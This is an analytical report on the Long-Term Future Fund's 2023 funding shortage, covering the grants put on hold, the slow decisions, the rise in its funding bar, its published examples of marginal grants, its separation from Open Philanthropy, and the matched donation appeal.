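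| Month in 2023 | Grants listed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| May | 7 | $221,000 |
| June | 16 | $238,000 |
| July | 9 | $390,000 |
| August | 8 | $400,000 |
| September | 8 | $165,000 |
| October | 19 | $514,000 |
| November | 7 | $208,000 |

The jump in October came soon after new donations eased the shortage, so the LTFF may well have been releasing grants it had held. Two of the October grants, for $14,880 each, paid for research the recipients had already done. But several others went to people continuing SERI MATS projects, and a new group of applicants from that programme could also explain the jump. The dates on the list also don't reliably show when money was paid out. Bergal reported spending of about $1 million a month in the spring, but the list has only $221,000 for May.

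In the April 2023 report, the managers marked three grants as approved but not yet paid, without explaining whether they had been on hold or were going through the usual checks: $220,000 for Turner's AI safety research, $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish's new organisation, Palisade Research, and $10,840 for a workshop on AI consciousness. Palisade's grant reappears in the later list with a July 2023 date.

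### Slow decisions

Besides those whose grants were on hold for lack of money, many applicants were waiting for someone to read their applications. In September 2023 Zhang put the median wait at about a month and the average at about two months, and called this "obviously very bad". Bergal had reported similar figures of 29 and 54 days.

Most of the causes Bergal described had nothing to do with donations. Year-round deadlines strained the part-time managers, and she had become a bottleneck because checking new managers' work took her much longer than checking experienced managers' work. Hiring people she was less confident in had only added to the checking. But she also thought the LTFF had become significantly less reliable over the previous year, especially in the eight months since FTX collapsed.

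The funding shortage then left managers even shorter of time. Zhang was putting fundraising and public posts ahead of quick replies to applicants. Eth noticed that managers were deliberating longer over each borderline case, because a higher bar meant choosing between better projects. Zhang thought managers' time had historically been a major constraint on the LTFF, but money was the bigger problem in September 2023. More donations would have released the held grants at once, but would have done much less for applicants whose forms nobody had opened, unless the fund could also find good managers to hire.

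Ryan Carey, a participant in the September session, called the delays a severe malfunction. The LTFF still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, and he doubted that donors looking for an alternative to Open Philanthropy should choose a fund that could not meet its own deadlines. Parikh thought this was unfair, because he had heard similar complaints about all the comparable funders. Abraham Rowe, who had long raised money for charities, guessed that 80% of foundations took longer than two months. Habryka blamed the delays on a fivefold increase in applications over the past one or two years. By the fund's figures, monthly applications had risen fivefold since 2020 but only about two and a half times since late 2021.

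These comparisons were little help to applicants who needed an answer before a job offer expired or a university term began. For them, a late approval could be as bad as a rejection, but counts of rejected projects would not include it. Bergal changed the application form to warn that the LTFF might miss applicants' deadlines and to encourage people in a hurry to apply elsewhere as well. In September she suggested that the fund return to fixed application rounds if it could not hire more full-time staff, especially a full-time chair, within a few months.

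## August 2023: what the fund said each level of budget would buy

In August 2023, while some approved grants were still on hold, the LTFF's managers tried to show donors what more money would pay for. Zhang and Parikh, with considerable help from Eth, published a list of invented but realistic projects, sorted by how much the fund would have to raise to afford them. Until then, outsiders had little information about what the fund would support. One reader had been learning this from its grants database, which covers only successful applications.

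The list makes up most of the Long-Term Future Fund's post on marginal grants. Zhang and Parikh asked for money but also told donors when to give elsewhere. Open Philanthropy had offered to add two dollars for every dollar that others gave, up to a limit, so a gift of $1,000 would bring the fund $3,000. A donor who thought Open Philanthropy's $2,000 would otherwise do no good should choose another charity only if a dollar there did more than three times as much good as a dollar at the LTFF. A donor who thought the $2,000 would otherwise go to something just as useful could ignore the match, and should give to any charity that was even slightly better. Zhang and Parikh left donors to decide where they stood between these two views.

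### How Zhang and Parikh built the list

Once Parikh had ranked six months of applications and added up their costs, he grouped them by the total budget the fund would need to reach them on the list. An application went in the $1 million group if the better-scoring ones came to $800,000, for instance, and in the $5 million group if they came to $3 million. He and Zhang drew applications at random from each group, and Zhang changed and combined them so that readers could not identify the applicants.

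Zhang explained this disguise more fully that October in *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?*, which included a similar list he made for the sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund. If that fund had supported effective altruism groups in Oregon and Oklahoma, he might change the amounts and describe one grant to a group in British Columbia, which he considered similar in population and economic output. The examples are therefore better evidence of the kinds of projects at each level than of exact grant amounts.

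Each level lists only the projects that the LTFF would add to those at the lower levels. With $1.2 million, the fund would pay for everything at the $100,000 and $1 million levels and for $200,000 worth of projects from the $5 million level. Each budget covers six months, and Zhang and Parikh assumed that the rate and quality of applications would stay about the same.

Ranking by score gives a fund the most for its money only if the scores already allow for cost. Otherwise a $120,000 project with a score of 3.2 would come before four $30,000 projects with scores of 3.1, although the four together would probably do far more good. The managers did take cost into account, but informally. In the comments on the payout report by Bergal and colleagues, one manager described comparing applications with a grant that only just deserved funding. If an application cost three times as much as that grant,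 the manager asked whether it would be better to fund it or three more borderline projects. In another comment, someone on the fund's side guessed that managers explicitly estimated costs and benefits for 5–20% of grants.

### The five levels

Zhang and Parikh did not think $100,000 was a realistic budget. Many of the managers would probably quit, and those who remained would do more good by referring applicants to other funders. But they listed what they would still want to fund:

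- $40,000 for a four-month fellowship for a senior contractor who was vital to a leading AI safety research organisation.
- $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced AI models fail. The applicant lived somewhere cheap.

The only other example was a $4,000 trip for an expert to work with a biosecurity team. Some managers and advisers would have refused to fund any biosecurity work on such a small budget.

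The $1 million level was roughly what the fund already had, counting its reserves and firm promises. It was only a fifth or a sixth of what the LTFF had been spending. It would add:

- $120,000 for a researcher with a machine learning PhD to spend a year on a new approach to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.
- $50,000 for a technology policy consultant to advise an American think tank for six months on a new division for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future.
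- $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety.

The managers were aiming for $5 million. With that much they could return to a bar of 2.5 and add:

- $75,000 for a talented recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher for nine months on safety evaluations, which test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour.
- $2,500 for a researcher with legal expertise to spend two weeks on a paper about how antitrust law affects cooperation on AI safety.
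- $50 an hour for a cybersecurity PhD to learn about AI safety and study security questions in AI governance.

With $7.5 million, the bar could go back to 2.0, where it had been before FTX collapsed. The LTFF had never spent that much in six months, even under the old bar, because it had not received enough applications that cleared it. By 2023 applications were both more numerous and better on average. This level would add:

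- $85,000 for a computer science PhD to spend a year on agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions. An earlier grant had paid this person to study machine learning safety, without substantial results.
- $11,000 for more human ratings in studies that compared ways of fine-tuning language models.

A budget of $10 million would bring the bar lower than it had ever been. The additions include:

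- $40,000 for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a notable institution for six months.
- $75,000 for a master's degree in conflict and security, with a focus on AI and geopolitics.
- $2,000 for a PhD student to present an alignment paper at a prestigious conference, although the managers did not think the research was particularly valuable.

Zhang and Parikh did not promise to spend $10 million this way. With that much money, they might have started projects of their own or reconsidered their policy of not saving. Whatever the budget, they would have refused projects they expected to do more harm than good.

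The lists are also not an exact forecast of what the managers would fund with less money. At Zhang's question-and-answer session in September, someone from the fund said it had recently decided, with no manager objecting, to put almost all of its limited money into alignment grants. The biosecurity trip at the $100,000 level might well have been passed over for an alignment project with a lower score. So might a $15,000 grant at the $5 million level to send materials engineers to a conference on reducing biological risks.

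### The second rise, from 2.5 to 2.9

By the time the post appeared, the managers had raised the bar from 2.5 to 2.9, which put it between the $1 million and $5 million levels. The LTFF was short of cash, and they could not be sure it would have enough to pay for everything they would have approved at 2.5.

The new bar of 2.9 was probably closely related to the hold on the bottom 40% of grants that had passed the old bar of 2.5. In September, Zhang said the fund was holding grants that fell between the two bars. If these were mostly the same grants, about 40% of those that passed at 2.5 scored below 2.9.

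This allows a rough estimate of the cost of a bar of 2.9, which the LTFF did not publish. If the grants on hold were about as expensive as the others, the remaining 60% would cost about $3 million of the $5 million. The LTFF had about $1 million in reserves and promises. In their appeal later that month, Linch and calebp expected another $2.1 million over six months from ordinary donations and Open Philanthropy's match. Together that is $3.1 million, so the managers may have set the bar at what they could expect to afford. They did not explain how they chose 2.9, and the similarity between the two totals could be a coincidence.

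On this estimate, the second rise in the bar would deny funding every six months to about $2 million of projects that would have passed in June. Zhang and Parikh warned that they would have to raise the bar again if donations did not arrive soon.

### Applicants near the bar

Some of the students and recent graduates whom Zhang considered typical of applicants near the bar wanted to do research. Others wanted to take an introductory course on AI safety, or to spend some months reading and thinking about which global risks were most pressing before changing careers.

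Zhang would rate such a person higher for further signs of dedication, a longer record in a relevant field or evidence of exceptional talent, and lower for dishonesty or a habit of taking risky actions alone. Rumours of bad conduct also counted against an applicant, even if the rumours were not serious enough for effective altruism's community health team to investigate. Two students could therefore submit nearly identical proposals and get different answers, and an outsider could not tell why from the proposals alone.

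A reader asked whether three people who each fell slightly short might succeed if they applied together as a research group. A grant evaluator thought this unlikely unless the group offered something specific, such as better mentors, and guessed that the fund, if anything, favoured individuals.

Zhang described these applicants as close to the current bar, but he placed the median one between 2.0 and 2.5, well short of 2.9. In the September session, Eth called a grant like this "well below the current funding threshold". An application that had narrowly missed the bar in early 2023 would have clearly missed it by August, even if the managers' opinion of it had stayed the same.

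Eth also expected that, in the longer run, the weakest grants worth making across the whole field would be only a bit better than this one. If he was right, the bar of 2.9 excluded some people the field would normally want to support, as well as many it would not.

### What the projects between 2.0 and 2.5 would cost

Zhang and Parikh gave a budget for each of the two earlier bars, so a reader can estimate the cost of the projects between them. The table also shows how much of each level the published examples cover.

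| Budget for six months | Bar | Money added at this level | Total cost of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | $100,000 | $99,000 |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $900,000 | $209,500 |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $4 million | $107,500, plus one hourly grant |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $2.5 million | $164,000 |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $2.5 million | $129,000 |

Projects worth about $2.5 million every six months scored between 2.0 and 2.5, an inference from the difference between the fund's $5 million and $7.5 million levels. That is a third of what the old bar would have funded, or about 72 projects at the LTFF's average grant of $34,600.

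The managers' earlier estimate of 28% was a share of grants, while one-third is a share of money. The two would agree if projects between the bars cost about 29% more on average than those above 2.5, but the budgets are too rough for that difference to mean much. Linch and calebp put ideal spending with the 2.5 bar at $1 million a month, or $6 million over six months, but still referred donors to the $5 million level for examples. If the true cost was $6 million, only $1.5 million of projects fell between the bars, or 20% of the total.

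A fair summary is $1.5–2.5 million every six months, or about 45 to 70 projects of average size. The 28% is within the corresponding range of 20–33%. The earlier estimate of about 40 extra rejections in the first four months of 2023, or about 60 in six months, also fits the project range.

The total of $7.5 million is plausible too. The LTFF spent about $5–6 million every six months in 2022, when the bar was 2.0 for most of the year. Monthly applications then rose by 30%. If the same share had passed and the average grant had stayed the same size, keeping the 2.0 bar would have cost $6.5–7.8 million every six months in 2023.

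The scores are a weaker part of the calculation because managers scored carefully only near the bar. Most of the six months of applications arrived while the bar was 2.5, so a 1.9 might not differ much from a 2.1. The 28% estimate has the same problem around 2.5. The two estimates roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring because each is weak where the other is stronger.

If managers scored projects more strictly as money ran short, a project that scored 2.2 in 2022 could have scored 1.8 a year later. In that case, $7.5 million would not have been enough to fund everything that met the 2022 standard, and the loss would be larger than estimated.

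Managers also used the scale differently. One manager usually gave a low positive score to grants they only weakly suspected would do harm, so that more confident colleagues could outvote the objection. Another gave such grants a negative score and offered to change it if others felt strongly. If an enthusiastic colleague gave an application a 4, a 1 from the first manager would make the average 2.5, while a −1 from the second would make it 1.5. The same doubt could therefore put a project above or below both bars, depending on which manager had it.

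The costs are also uncertain. Managers sometimes approved only part of a request, and they had no reason to negotiate with applicants they were about to reject, so a fund with more money might have paid less for these projects than the applicants asked. Some applicants would also have found money elsewhere or changed their plans. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the LTFF recommended $6.29 million in grants and paid out $5.36 million, according to Zhang and colleagues.

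Even if the shortfall was $2.5 million, it included projects outside AI safety. Of the four examples at the $7.5 million level, two are AI research, and the other two would teach project management and communication to the staff of longtermist organisations. Four examples are far too few to estimate how the rest of the money would be divided.

If 40% of the grants that cleared 2.5 scored below 2.9, the second rise in the bar excluded about $2 million to $2.4 million more. Together, the two rises would then have excluded between $3.9 million and $4.5 million of projects every six months, more than half of what the fund would have paid for at the bar of early 2022.

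### Whether the projects get worse

The grants at the best level look clearly stronger than those at the worst. At $100,000, one applicant was vital to a leading organisation and another had strong recommendations. By $10 million, the fund would be paying for a student to present research that the managers did not find especially valuable.

The decline is much harder to see in between. The $1 million level includes $32,000 for a former research manager with a repetitive strain injury to take four months away from work, get physical therapy and explore a career in independent research, possibly on whether digital minds could have feelings. The engineer at the $10 million level was already doing alignment research at a notable institution. Many readers would probably rank the engineer above the former manager.

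The managers may have had good reasons for their order. Zhang and Parikh pointed out that their short descriptions left out much about the applicants and their fit for the projects, both of which strongly affected decisions. They also discouraged applicants from copying the projects at the top, because they did not expect this to improve anyone's chances or work. One reader who worked on software still took the list rather personally, and it made them think that funding their work might be a bad idea and that they should perhaps earn money to donate instead.

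The clearest drop in quality is probably between $5 million and $7.5 million. The $5 million examples include a graduate with a senior collaborator and a legal researcher with a specific question. At $7.5 million, one applicant had not achieved much with a previous grant, and two of the four projects would support AI safety only indirectly, if at all. The ranking should also be most reliable here, because the line between these levels was the actual bar for funding during most of the six months. Managers had little reason to rank projects at the $100,000 level accurately against those at $1 million, since they would normally have funded both.

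But Zhang wrote the descriptions knowing which level each project belonged to. He may have mentioned the disappointing earlier grant partly because it helped to explain the low score, and left out similar problems in projects with higher scores. A better test would be to remove the budgets, shuffle the examples and ask people who know the field to put them back in order.

A reader also questioned how Zhang and Parikh had drawn the examples. They had apparently given every application in a group the same chance, but a donor wants to know what a typical dollar buys. If a group had ten grants of $5,000 and one of $150,000, such a draw would pick a small grant ten times out of eleven, although the large one accounts for three-quarters of the money. The reader suggested making each grant's chance proportional to its size. This would matter because, by the reader's count, 5% of LTFF grants were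 for about $2,000 or less and another 5% were for about $169,000 or more. Someone from the fund's side replied that the point made sense.

The 19 examples with a fixed price cost $37,300 on average, close to the real average of $34,600 and about what one would expect if every grant had an equal chance of being chosen. Choosing grants in proportion to their size would have included more large ones, and could have made any budget level look better or worse. The examples at the $5 million level cover less than 3% of the money that level would add, so a few expensive projects could matter more to a donor than all the listed examples.

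The same reader noticed that the examples mentioned only AI and biosecurity. Only a small share of applications were on other subjects, so a short random list could easily include none of them, even if they were just as likely to succeed.

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which he wrote some years before publishing it in 2026, Sempere considered using the LTFF, whose early grants he had reviewed, as a benchmark for other grants. He decided against it, partly because he thought the value of another dollar to the fund fell fairly steeply as its budget grew. He also estimated that managers spent only about an hour on each grant, so he was not sure others should defer to their judgement.

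The scores do not measure good done per dollar, so they cannot confirm how steep the decline was. A project with a score of 2.9 might be slightly better than one with a score of 2.0, or ten times better. In the August appeal, Habryka said he thought the next $1.3 million in donations, including the match, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, but he was unsure about the value of donations beyond about $2 million. His doubts were partly about the applications and partly about the LTFF's future. In September he explained that he wanted donors to give the fund a modest amount, not a huge one, because its few staff were already struggling to keep up.

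## August to December 2023: the public appeal and how far it closed the gap

On 2 August 2023, while the managers were still holding back approved grants, EA Funds announced that the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund would become more independent of Open Philanthropy. The LTFF could no longer count on fixed grants from Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 40% of the fund's money in 2022. Four weeks later, Zhang and Parikh publicly asked donors for $2.7 million.

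### The separation from Open Philanthropy

EA Funds shared staff with Open Philanthropy and received money from it. Bergal had worked at Open Philanthropy since April 2021, shortly after she became the LTFF's chair. Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, also worked there. Their supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of Effective Ventures and met Parikh regularly to advise him on running EA Funds. Open Philanthropy had also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs over the previous year.

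Parikh pointed out that Open Philanthropy had provided less than half of the LTFF's money and attached few conditions to its grants. But after the FTX Future Fund closed, he and Open Philanthropy both became keener on a visibly independent grantmaker. Open Philanthropy's staff proposed the first steps earlier in 2023, partly to limit the damage that either organisation could do to the other's reputation.

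Parikh hoped that people with small projects would depend less on a single funder and feel freer to disagree with it. EA Funds could also support work that Open Philanthropy found less promising. Some of the influence he wanted to reduce came from EA Funds' own managers, who had argued in several conversations for giving Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either he or the Open Philanthropy employee who assessed EA Funds thought necessary.

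Daniel stepped down on the day of the announcement, and Bergal planned to leave in October. Parikh expected to have trouble replacing them, to spend much more time on fundraising, and to reject promising applications that would have met other funders' standards. If he was right, the separation was one cause of the rejections that followed, along with the FTX collapse and the growing number of applicants.

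Most readers welcomed the change, but JJ Hepburn wrote that a bad experience with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to shut down AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. Parikh apologised and asked for details, which Hepburn did not give in public. Another reader was leaning towards earning money to donate and doing AI safety work for only a few hours a week, and was alarmed that one person's earnings might plausibly dwarf the current budget.

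### What the match was worth

Under the old arrangement, an extra dollar from a donor might not have increased the LTFF's budget, because Open Philanthropy could respond by giving a dollar less. For six months from 2 August, Open Philanthropy would instead give $2 for every $1 donated, up to $3.5 million for each fund. Donors had to give a fund $1.75 million for it to receive the full match.

This was generous by past standards. Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF about $3 million in all of 2022, 40% of the $7.4 million the fund received. But the money now depended on other donors, and Open Philanthropy did not promise to continue after the six months.

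Zabel said in the announcement that she wanted the match to amplify the judgement of outsiders who had looked at the LTFF and thought it worth supporting. Open Philanthropy would therefore not match gifts from a funder that gave the two funds more than $5 million a year, since the LTFF might come to depend on another large donor. She warned readers not to treat the match as a strong endorsement. In her experience, the two funds had reasonable processes and had often supported projects that seemed valuable but that Open Philanthropy had not come across. The $3.5 million would otherwise probably have gone to Open Philanthropy's other grants for the long-term future.

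The value of a $1 gift therefore depended on the value of those other grants, as Zhang and Parikh had already told donors. Suppose a dollar in Open Philanthropy's other grants does *r* times as much good as a dollar at the LTFF. A $1 gift brings the LTFF $3 but takes $2 from those other grants, so its net value is 3 − 2*r*. Zhang gave two examples in the comments on the appeal. If *r* is 0.9, the gift is worth $1.20, and if *r* is 0.1, it is worth $2.80. By this formula, a gift does net harm if *r* is above 1.5.

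### How the appeal arrived at $2.7 million

In the announcement, Parikh expected the LTFF to receive about $120,000 a month from donors, or $360,000 with the match. He was confident that it could spend $1 million a month on projects above its bar, which left a gap of $640,000 a month, or $3.84 million over six months. He calculated that another $1.27 million from donors would close the gap, because the match would triple it. But he seems to have overlooked the limit on the match. Under his plan, donors would have given about $2 million in total, and Open Philanthropy would have had to add $4 million, half a million more than it had offered.

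By the end of August, Linch and calebp had allowed for the limit. They also added $200,000 for the LTFF's share of EA Funds' operating costs, which brought the total for six months to $6.2 million. Parikh now expected about $700,000 from individual donors if past trends continued. The match would raise this to $2.1 million, leaving a shortfall of $4.1 million.

| | From donors | From Open Philanthropy | Total |
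|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without an appeal | $0.70 million | $1.40 million | $2.10 million |
| Further donations up to the limit | $1.05 million | $2.10 million | $3.15 million |
| Further donations above the limit | $0.95 million | None | $0.95 million |
| Total | $2.70 million | $3.50 million | $6.20 million |

The LTFF therefore needed another $2 million from donors to close a gap of $4.1 million. The match would run out after the first $1.05 million, so the remaining $950,000 would be unmatched.

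That $2 million depends heavily on the estimated cost of the 2.5 bar, which was $6 million in the appeal but $5 million in the post on marginal grants. With the lower figure, the shortfall would be $3.1 million and the match would cover almost all the extra donations, so donors would need to give only about $1 million more. The calculation also leaves out the LTFF's existing reserve of about $1 million. If the managers could have spent all of it, the shortfall would again have been $3.1 million.

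### What Habryka and Chan told donors

Linch and calebp included statements from two managers. Habryka thought $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen, and donors had to give only $430,000 of it. He advised them to give immediately rather than wait until December. He expected more and larger funders to step in by then, but applications like those from the SERI MATS participants needed funding sooner.

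Habryka's praise for these applications is more convincing because his doubts about the LTFF had kept him from fundraising for it publicly. In Zhang's September session, Bergal guessed that he mostly meant technical AI safety work, but she had not looked closely at the highest-rated grants and would not say whether she agreed with him.

Lawrence Chan, a new guest manager who worked on safety standards for AI companies, had just evaluated a batch of AI safety applications. He wanted to fund a third to a half of them and thought the LTFF could use another $2–3 million. Linch and calebp added that the LTFF would fund a much smaller share at its funding levels at the time.

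Chan's range is close to the LTFF's acceptance rates for 2022 and early 2023, which were 37% counting desk rejections and 50% without them. His statement therefore suggests that the LTFF could no longer afford to fund its usual share of applications. It does not show that these applications were unusually good. He did not give the size of the batch, so readers cannot calculate the number of rejected projects from his fraction.

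### How much money came in

The appeal raised money quickly at first. By 13 September, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, which the match raised to $3.3 million. This was enough to spend $550,000 a month, against a target of $1 million. Zhang estimated that the money would pay for everything at the $1 million level of the marginal-grant list and about half the projects at the $5 million level. He no longer considered the LTFF "very funding constrained" for the next six months, although it could still make good use of more money.

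Donations then slowed. On 16 November Parikh, posting as calebp (2023), reported in *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* that donors had given about $1.28 million of the $1.75 million that Open Philanthropy would match. On 21 December Zhang announced that donations had reached the limit.

| Date in 2023 | Donations eligible for the match | Total with the match | Share of the $6.2 million target |
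|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | $1.1 million, including firm promises | $3.3 million | 53% |
| 16 November | $1.28 million | $3.84 million | 62% |
| 21 December | $1.75 million | $5.25 million | 85% |

About $180,000 came in between the first two dates, a slower rate than the $120,000 a month that Parikh had expected without any appeal. The actual rate was probably somewhat higher, because the September figure already counted pledges that donors may have paid in October or November. Another $470,000 arrived in the next five weeks, the usual time for end-of-year donations.

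The $5.25 million covered a little over three-quarters of the original shortfall. The $950,000 still missing is the part that Open Philanthropy would not match. Donations made after the match ended and gifts from excluded large funders, if there were any, would reduce that gap. By the lower estimate of what the 2.5 bar cost, the LTFF had already raised enough.

The appeal may have changed the timing of donations more than the total. Zhang thought that if the LTFF had waited until November to ask, it would have received $1–2 million from donors at the end of the year, or $3–5.5 million with the match. The actual total of $5.25 million is within that range. If Zhang was right, the main benefit was having $3.3 million by mid-September, when SERI MATS graduates and other applicants on hold needed an answer.

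Some of the money also came from funders who might have supported similar projects anyway. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher and former LTFF manager, had a budget to give away through Manifund, a site where selected people choose how to grant other donors' money. He decided to give most of what remained to the LTFF. The fund's Manifund page lists his one reservation, that sending the money to an existing grantmaker partly defeated the purpose of Manifund. Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million also came from its budget for similar causes. The LTFF's gain was therefore much larger than any gain for AI safety as a whole.

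Donors were less interested in the EA Infrastructure Fund, which had the same matching offer and had relied on Open Philanthropy for 84% of its money in 2022. By 21 December the fund had secured only $1.3 million of the $3.5 million available from Open Philanthropy.

### Whether the money had to come at once

Aaron Bergman, a reader of the appeal, asked how urgent it was. Parikh guessed that $100 in August was as useful to the LTFF as $140 three months later, or $350 six months later, when the match would be over. He called these figures mostly a gut impression.

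The $350 looks alarming mainly because it would not be matched. The match turned $100 in August into $300 and $140 in November into $420, while $350 given after it ended would stay $350. So Parikh was asking for 40% more to wait three months, but only 17% more to wait six. This makes sense if he expected money to be plentiful after December, although this interpretation may read too much into rough guesses.

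Tyler Maule, another reader, found the three-month figure implausible. It implied an interest rate of 160% a year, or more than 280% with compounding. He argued that if money were worth that much more in August, regular donors would give early or somebody would take out a loan. Eth replied that the first step was to tell donors about the problem, as the LTFF was now doing.

Maule suggested that the LTFF borrow $300,000 against the $3–6 million it expected by the end of the year. He offered to donate immediately if EA Funds would send 120% of the amount to its Animal Welfare Fund in December, in effect a loan at 20% interest. Zhang was glad to have the option and planned to come back to it if the LTFF was still very short of money on 20 September. But he was more willing to borrow against a specific promise from a donor than against a forecast. The forecast implied that the appeal would bring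 in money soon, so the LTFF would need a loan only if the appeal failed, and in that case he would no longer trust the forecast.

Maule also asked why the LTFF did not pay half of each stipend upfront and the rest once large donors had arrived. Many of its grants paid people for 6 to 12 months, and he would rather fund 14 researchers in instalments than 10 in full. Zhang answered that a one-year grant was already insecure. With only three months of funding, many researchers would spend much of their time looking for other jobs, and some would leave for universities or companies. Project leaders would struggle to hire anyone, and he doubted the LTFF could pay for part of a graduate student's semester.

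These are good reasons not to make instalments the normal practice. They are less convincing for the applicants whose grants were on hold that summer, because they had no secure income from the LTFF either. A first payment would have let some of them start. Zhang, however, saw the choice as one between $100,000 that the LTFF definitely had and $140,000 that a donor might be thinking of giving but had not mentioned. Maule said he could understand preferring the money in hand.

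After the announcement of the separation, Robert Van Buskirk, who organised small volunteer projects, had suggested that the managers invite good applicants to submit cheaper versions of their projects. He said he would much rather receive 30% of what he asked for than be rejected. Parikh replied that many applicants already gave several budgets and that the managers were comfortable adjusting them, but he worried that applicants might accept a bad deal because they felt unable to refuse a funder. He also estimated that EA Funds spent about 100 times as long evaluating grants as raising money, and thought it should do more fundraising.

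### Whether Open Philanthropy thought the LTFF was below its bar

Parikh saw Open Philanthropy's past grants and its offer of a match as evidence that it valued donations to the LTFF above its other options. Michael St Jules disagreed in the comments, noting that Open Philanthropy was ending its guaranteed support and that about half of its earlier longtermist grants no longer met its bar for funding. He thought it quite plausible that the LTFF no longer met the bar either. He compared the match to the large final grant Open Philanthropy had made when it stopped working on criminal justice reform and handed that work to a separate organisation.

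St Jules also mentioned an explanation that did not imply a low opinion of the LTFF. Open Philanthropy might prefer to choose grants itself, and Bergal and Daniel would have more time to do so after stepping down as chairs.

Zabel's statement fits parts of both views. She spoke well of the funds' past work but wanted to reserve Open Philanthropy's support for the projects it thought best. The terms of the match provide little evidence about the LTFF in particular, because Open Philanthropy offered the EA Infrastructure Fund the same rate and limit.

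Zhang believed the shortage had raised the LTFF's bar so high that its marginal grants were noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's. He expected, with moderate confidence, that a typical longtermist grantmaker at Open Philanthropy would agree. If the appeal went well, he expected the two bars to be similar again by about October. As weak outside evidence for his view, he noted that other funders had given the LTFF money to distribute, while the LTFF had never done the same for them. He admitted this could also mean the LTFF was more power-hungry or not humble enough. As evidence against his view, no other institution had offered to cover the LTFF's shortfall.

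Habryka thought that Open Philanthropy could not have taken over the LTFF's work even if it liked the projects. He estimated that its longtermist community-building team of seven or eight full-time staff made 350–450 grants a year, or roughly 50 each, and that the LTFF made more than 160 per full-time equivalent. If the LTFF's applicants went to Open Philanthropy instead, he expected most of them to wait for months or be told that it had no time and that they should try funders like the LTFF.

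### Whether the grants might do harm

The LessWrong user sapphire wrote that they would have sent the LTFF $300,000–400,000 that day if they hadn't suspected that AI safety was really a front for funding AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. With the match, the gift would have been worth up to $1.2 million, or nearly 30% of the shortfall.

Zhang doubted that anyone working on the long-term future could be more than 60–70% sure that their work was good for the world, and he did not promise that the LTFF's was. Some people the LTFF had supported went on to work for AI companies such as Anthropic and DeepMind, and the fund had not kept good records of grants that turned out badly. Zhang thought, though, that its managers were more careful about speeding up AI than most comparable funders. A project with a 60% chance of helping can still be well worth funding if the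 possible benefits are large enough, so his percentages don't show how much good the LTFF did on average.

Habryka thought it unlikely that AI safety was a front. He found it more plausible that AI companies and people in the effective altruism network had captured the field and used it mainly to increase their own influence. He said he tried to counteract this in his own evaluations, but by then he handled only a small minority of the LTFF's applications.

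Chan argued that a shortage of grants could help AI companies. He thought most of the safety community's advances in AI capabilities came from people who were trying to make AI more capable. He made an exception for some early work on training language models with human ratings, which had helped make them commercially useful. But he knew people who were interviewing for capabilities teams at Anthropic because they wanted a reasonably secure job close to AI safety and could find nothing better. He strongly suspected that many of the applicants he wanted to fund, but could not, would be less likely to join such a company if they had a grant.

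If Chan was right, some rejections stopped a useful project and also moved a researcher into work Chan considered harmful. He had faced this choice himself, turning down an offer from Anthropic the previous December, but he did not say how many people he had in mind.

One of the managers also thought that the risk of grantees ending up in capabilities work depended on the LTFF's funding bar. While money was short, the fund could choose people who were already good enough to be hired by a company like Anthropic. More money would lead it to resume upskilling grants to less experienced people, who would be more likely to end up in capabilities work, though the manager still considered those grants worth making.

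### Whether money was the real limit

In July, John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher with an LTFF grant, had argued more broadly in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) that grantmakers were now short of money rather than good projects. For years, grantmakers had told him the opposite. He concluded that funders would find upskilling grants less attractive and that applicants who asked for less would have a better chance. He was not a grantmaker and relied mostly on what he had heard in conversation.

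Several replies supported him. Someone from FAR, an AI safety research organisation, said it could definitely use more funding. According to a rejection email sent to one Lightspeed Grants applicant, about 600 applicants had asked for around $150 million in the programme's latest round, and it had planned to distribute $5 million.

Those totals do not show how much good work went unfunded, since anyone can apply. The same applicant later estimated with a rough model that the high-quality requests might have come to only $2–3 million, in which case $5 million would have more than covered them. But the model's range ran from $25,000 to $25 million, so it is very weak evidence that $5 million was enough.

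Other readers thought grantmakers' time was a tighter limit than money. One had heard from Open Philanthropy staff that they did not have enough qualified people to give out AI safety money quickly. Another counted 53 grants for AI safety from Open Philanthropy in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, and 135 grants from the LTFF, averaging $38,000. A small grant can take as much work to check as a large one, so a funder with few staff has a strong reason to make large grants to organisations it already knows. A third reader objected that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for grants after the FTX collapse, which is what a funder would do if money were the problem.

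Shortages of money and of staff probably both limited grantmaking, but at different funders. Open Philanthropy had far more money than the LTFF but too few people to review small applications, so its large budget was not much help to a researcher who wanted $40,000. The LTFF was also short of staff, but by the summer it had scored and approved grants it could not afford.

The LTFF's own accounts also raised some doubt about the shortage. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Wentworth's post *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*, Anton Makiievskyi pointed out that the LTFF seemed to have $2 million in the bank. He said a list of 20 unfunded projects, worth $10 million altogether, would persuade him more than a general statement that the fund was short of money.

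Zhang replied that the actual balance was $1.8 million and that the LTFF had already promised some of it to applicants. The fund was also paying out more each month than it received, even after raising its bar twice. If it had promised roughly $800,000, his answer is consistent with the reserve of just under $1 million that the managers had reported in July. This comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different weeks.

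Makiievskyi accepted the explanation and said he was sorry not to have known about the LTFF's situation earlier. He asked how many of its donors knew. Zhang was not sure, because the managers had been spending their limited time on applications instead of talking to donors. Makiievskyi later gave to the LTFF because the match was "too good of a deal", but he still wanted the fund to list every project it planned to support, so that donors could see where their money went.

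## May 2023 to March 2024: acceptance rates and grant sizes compared with earlier years

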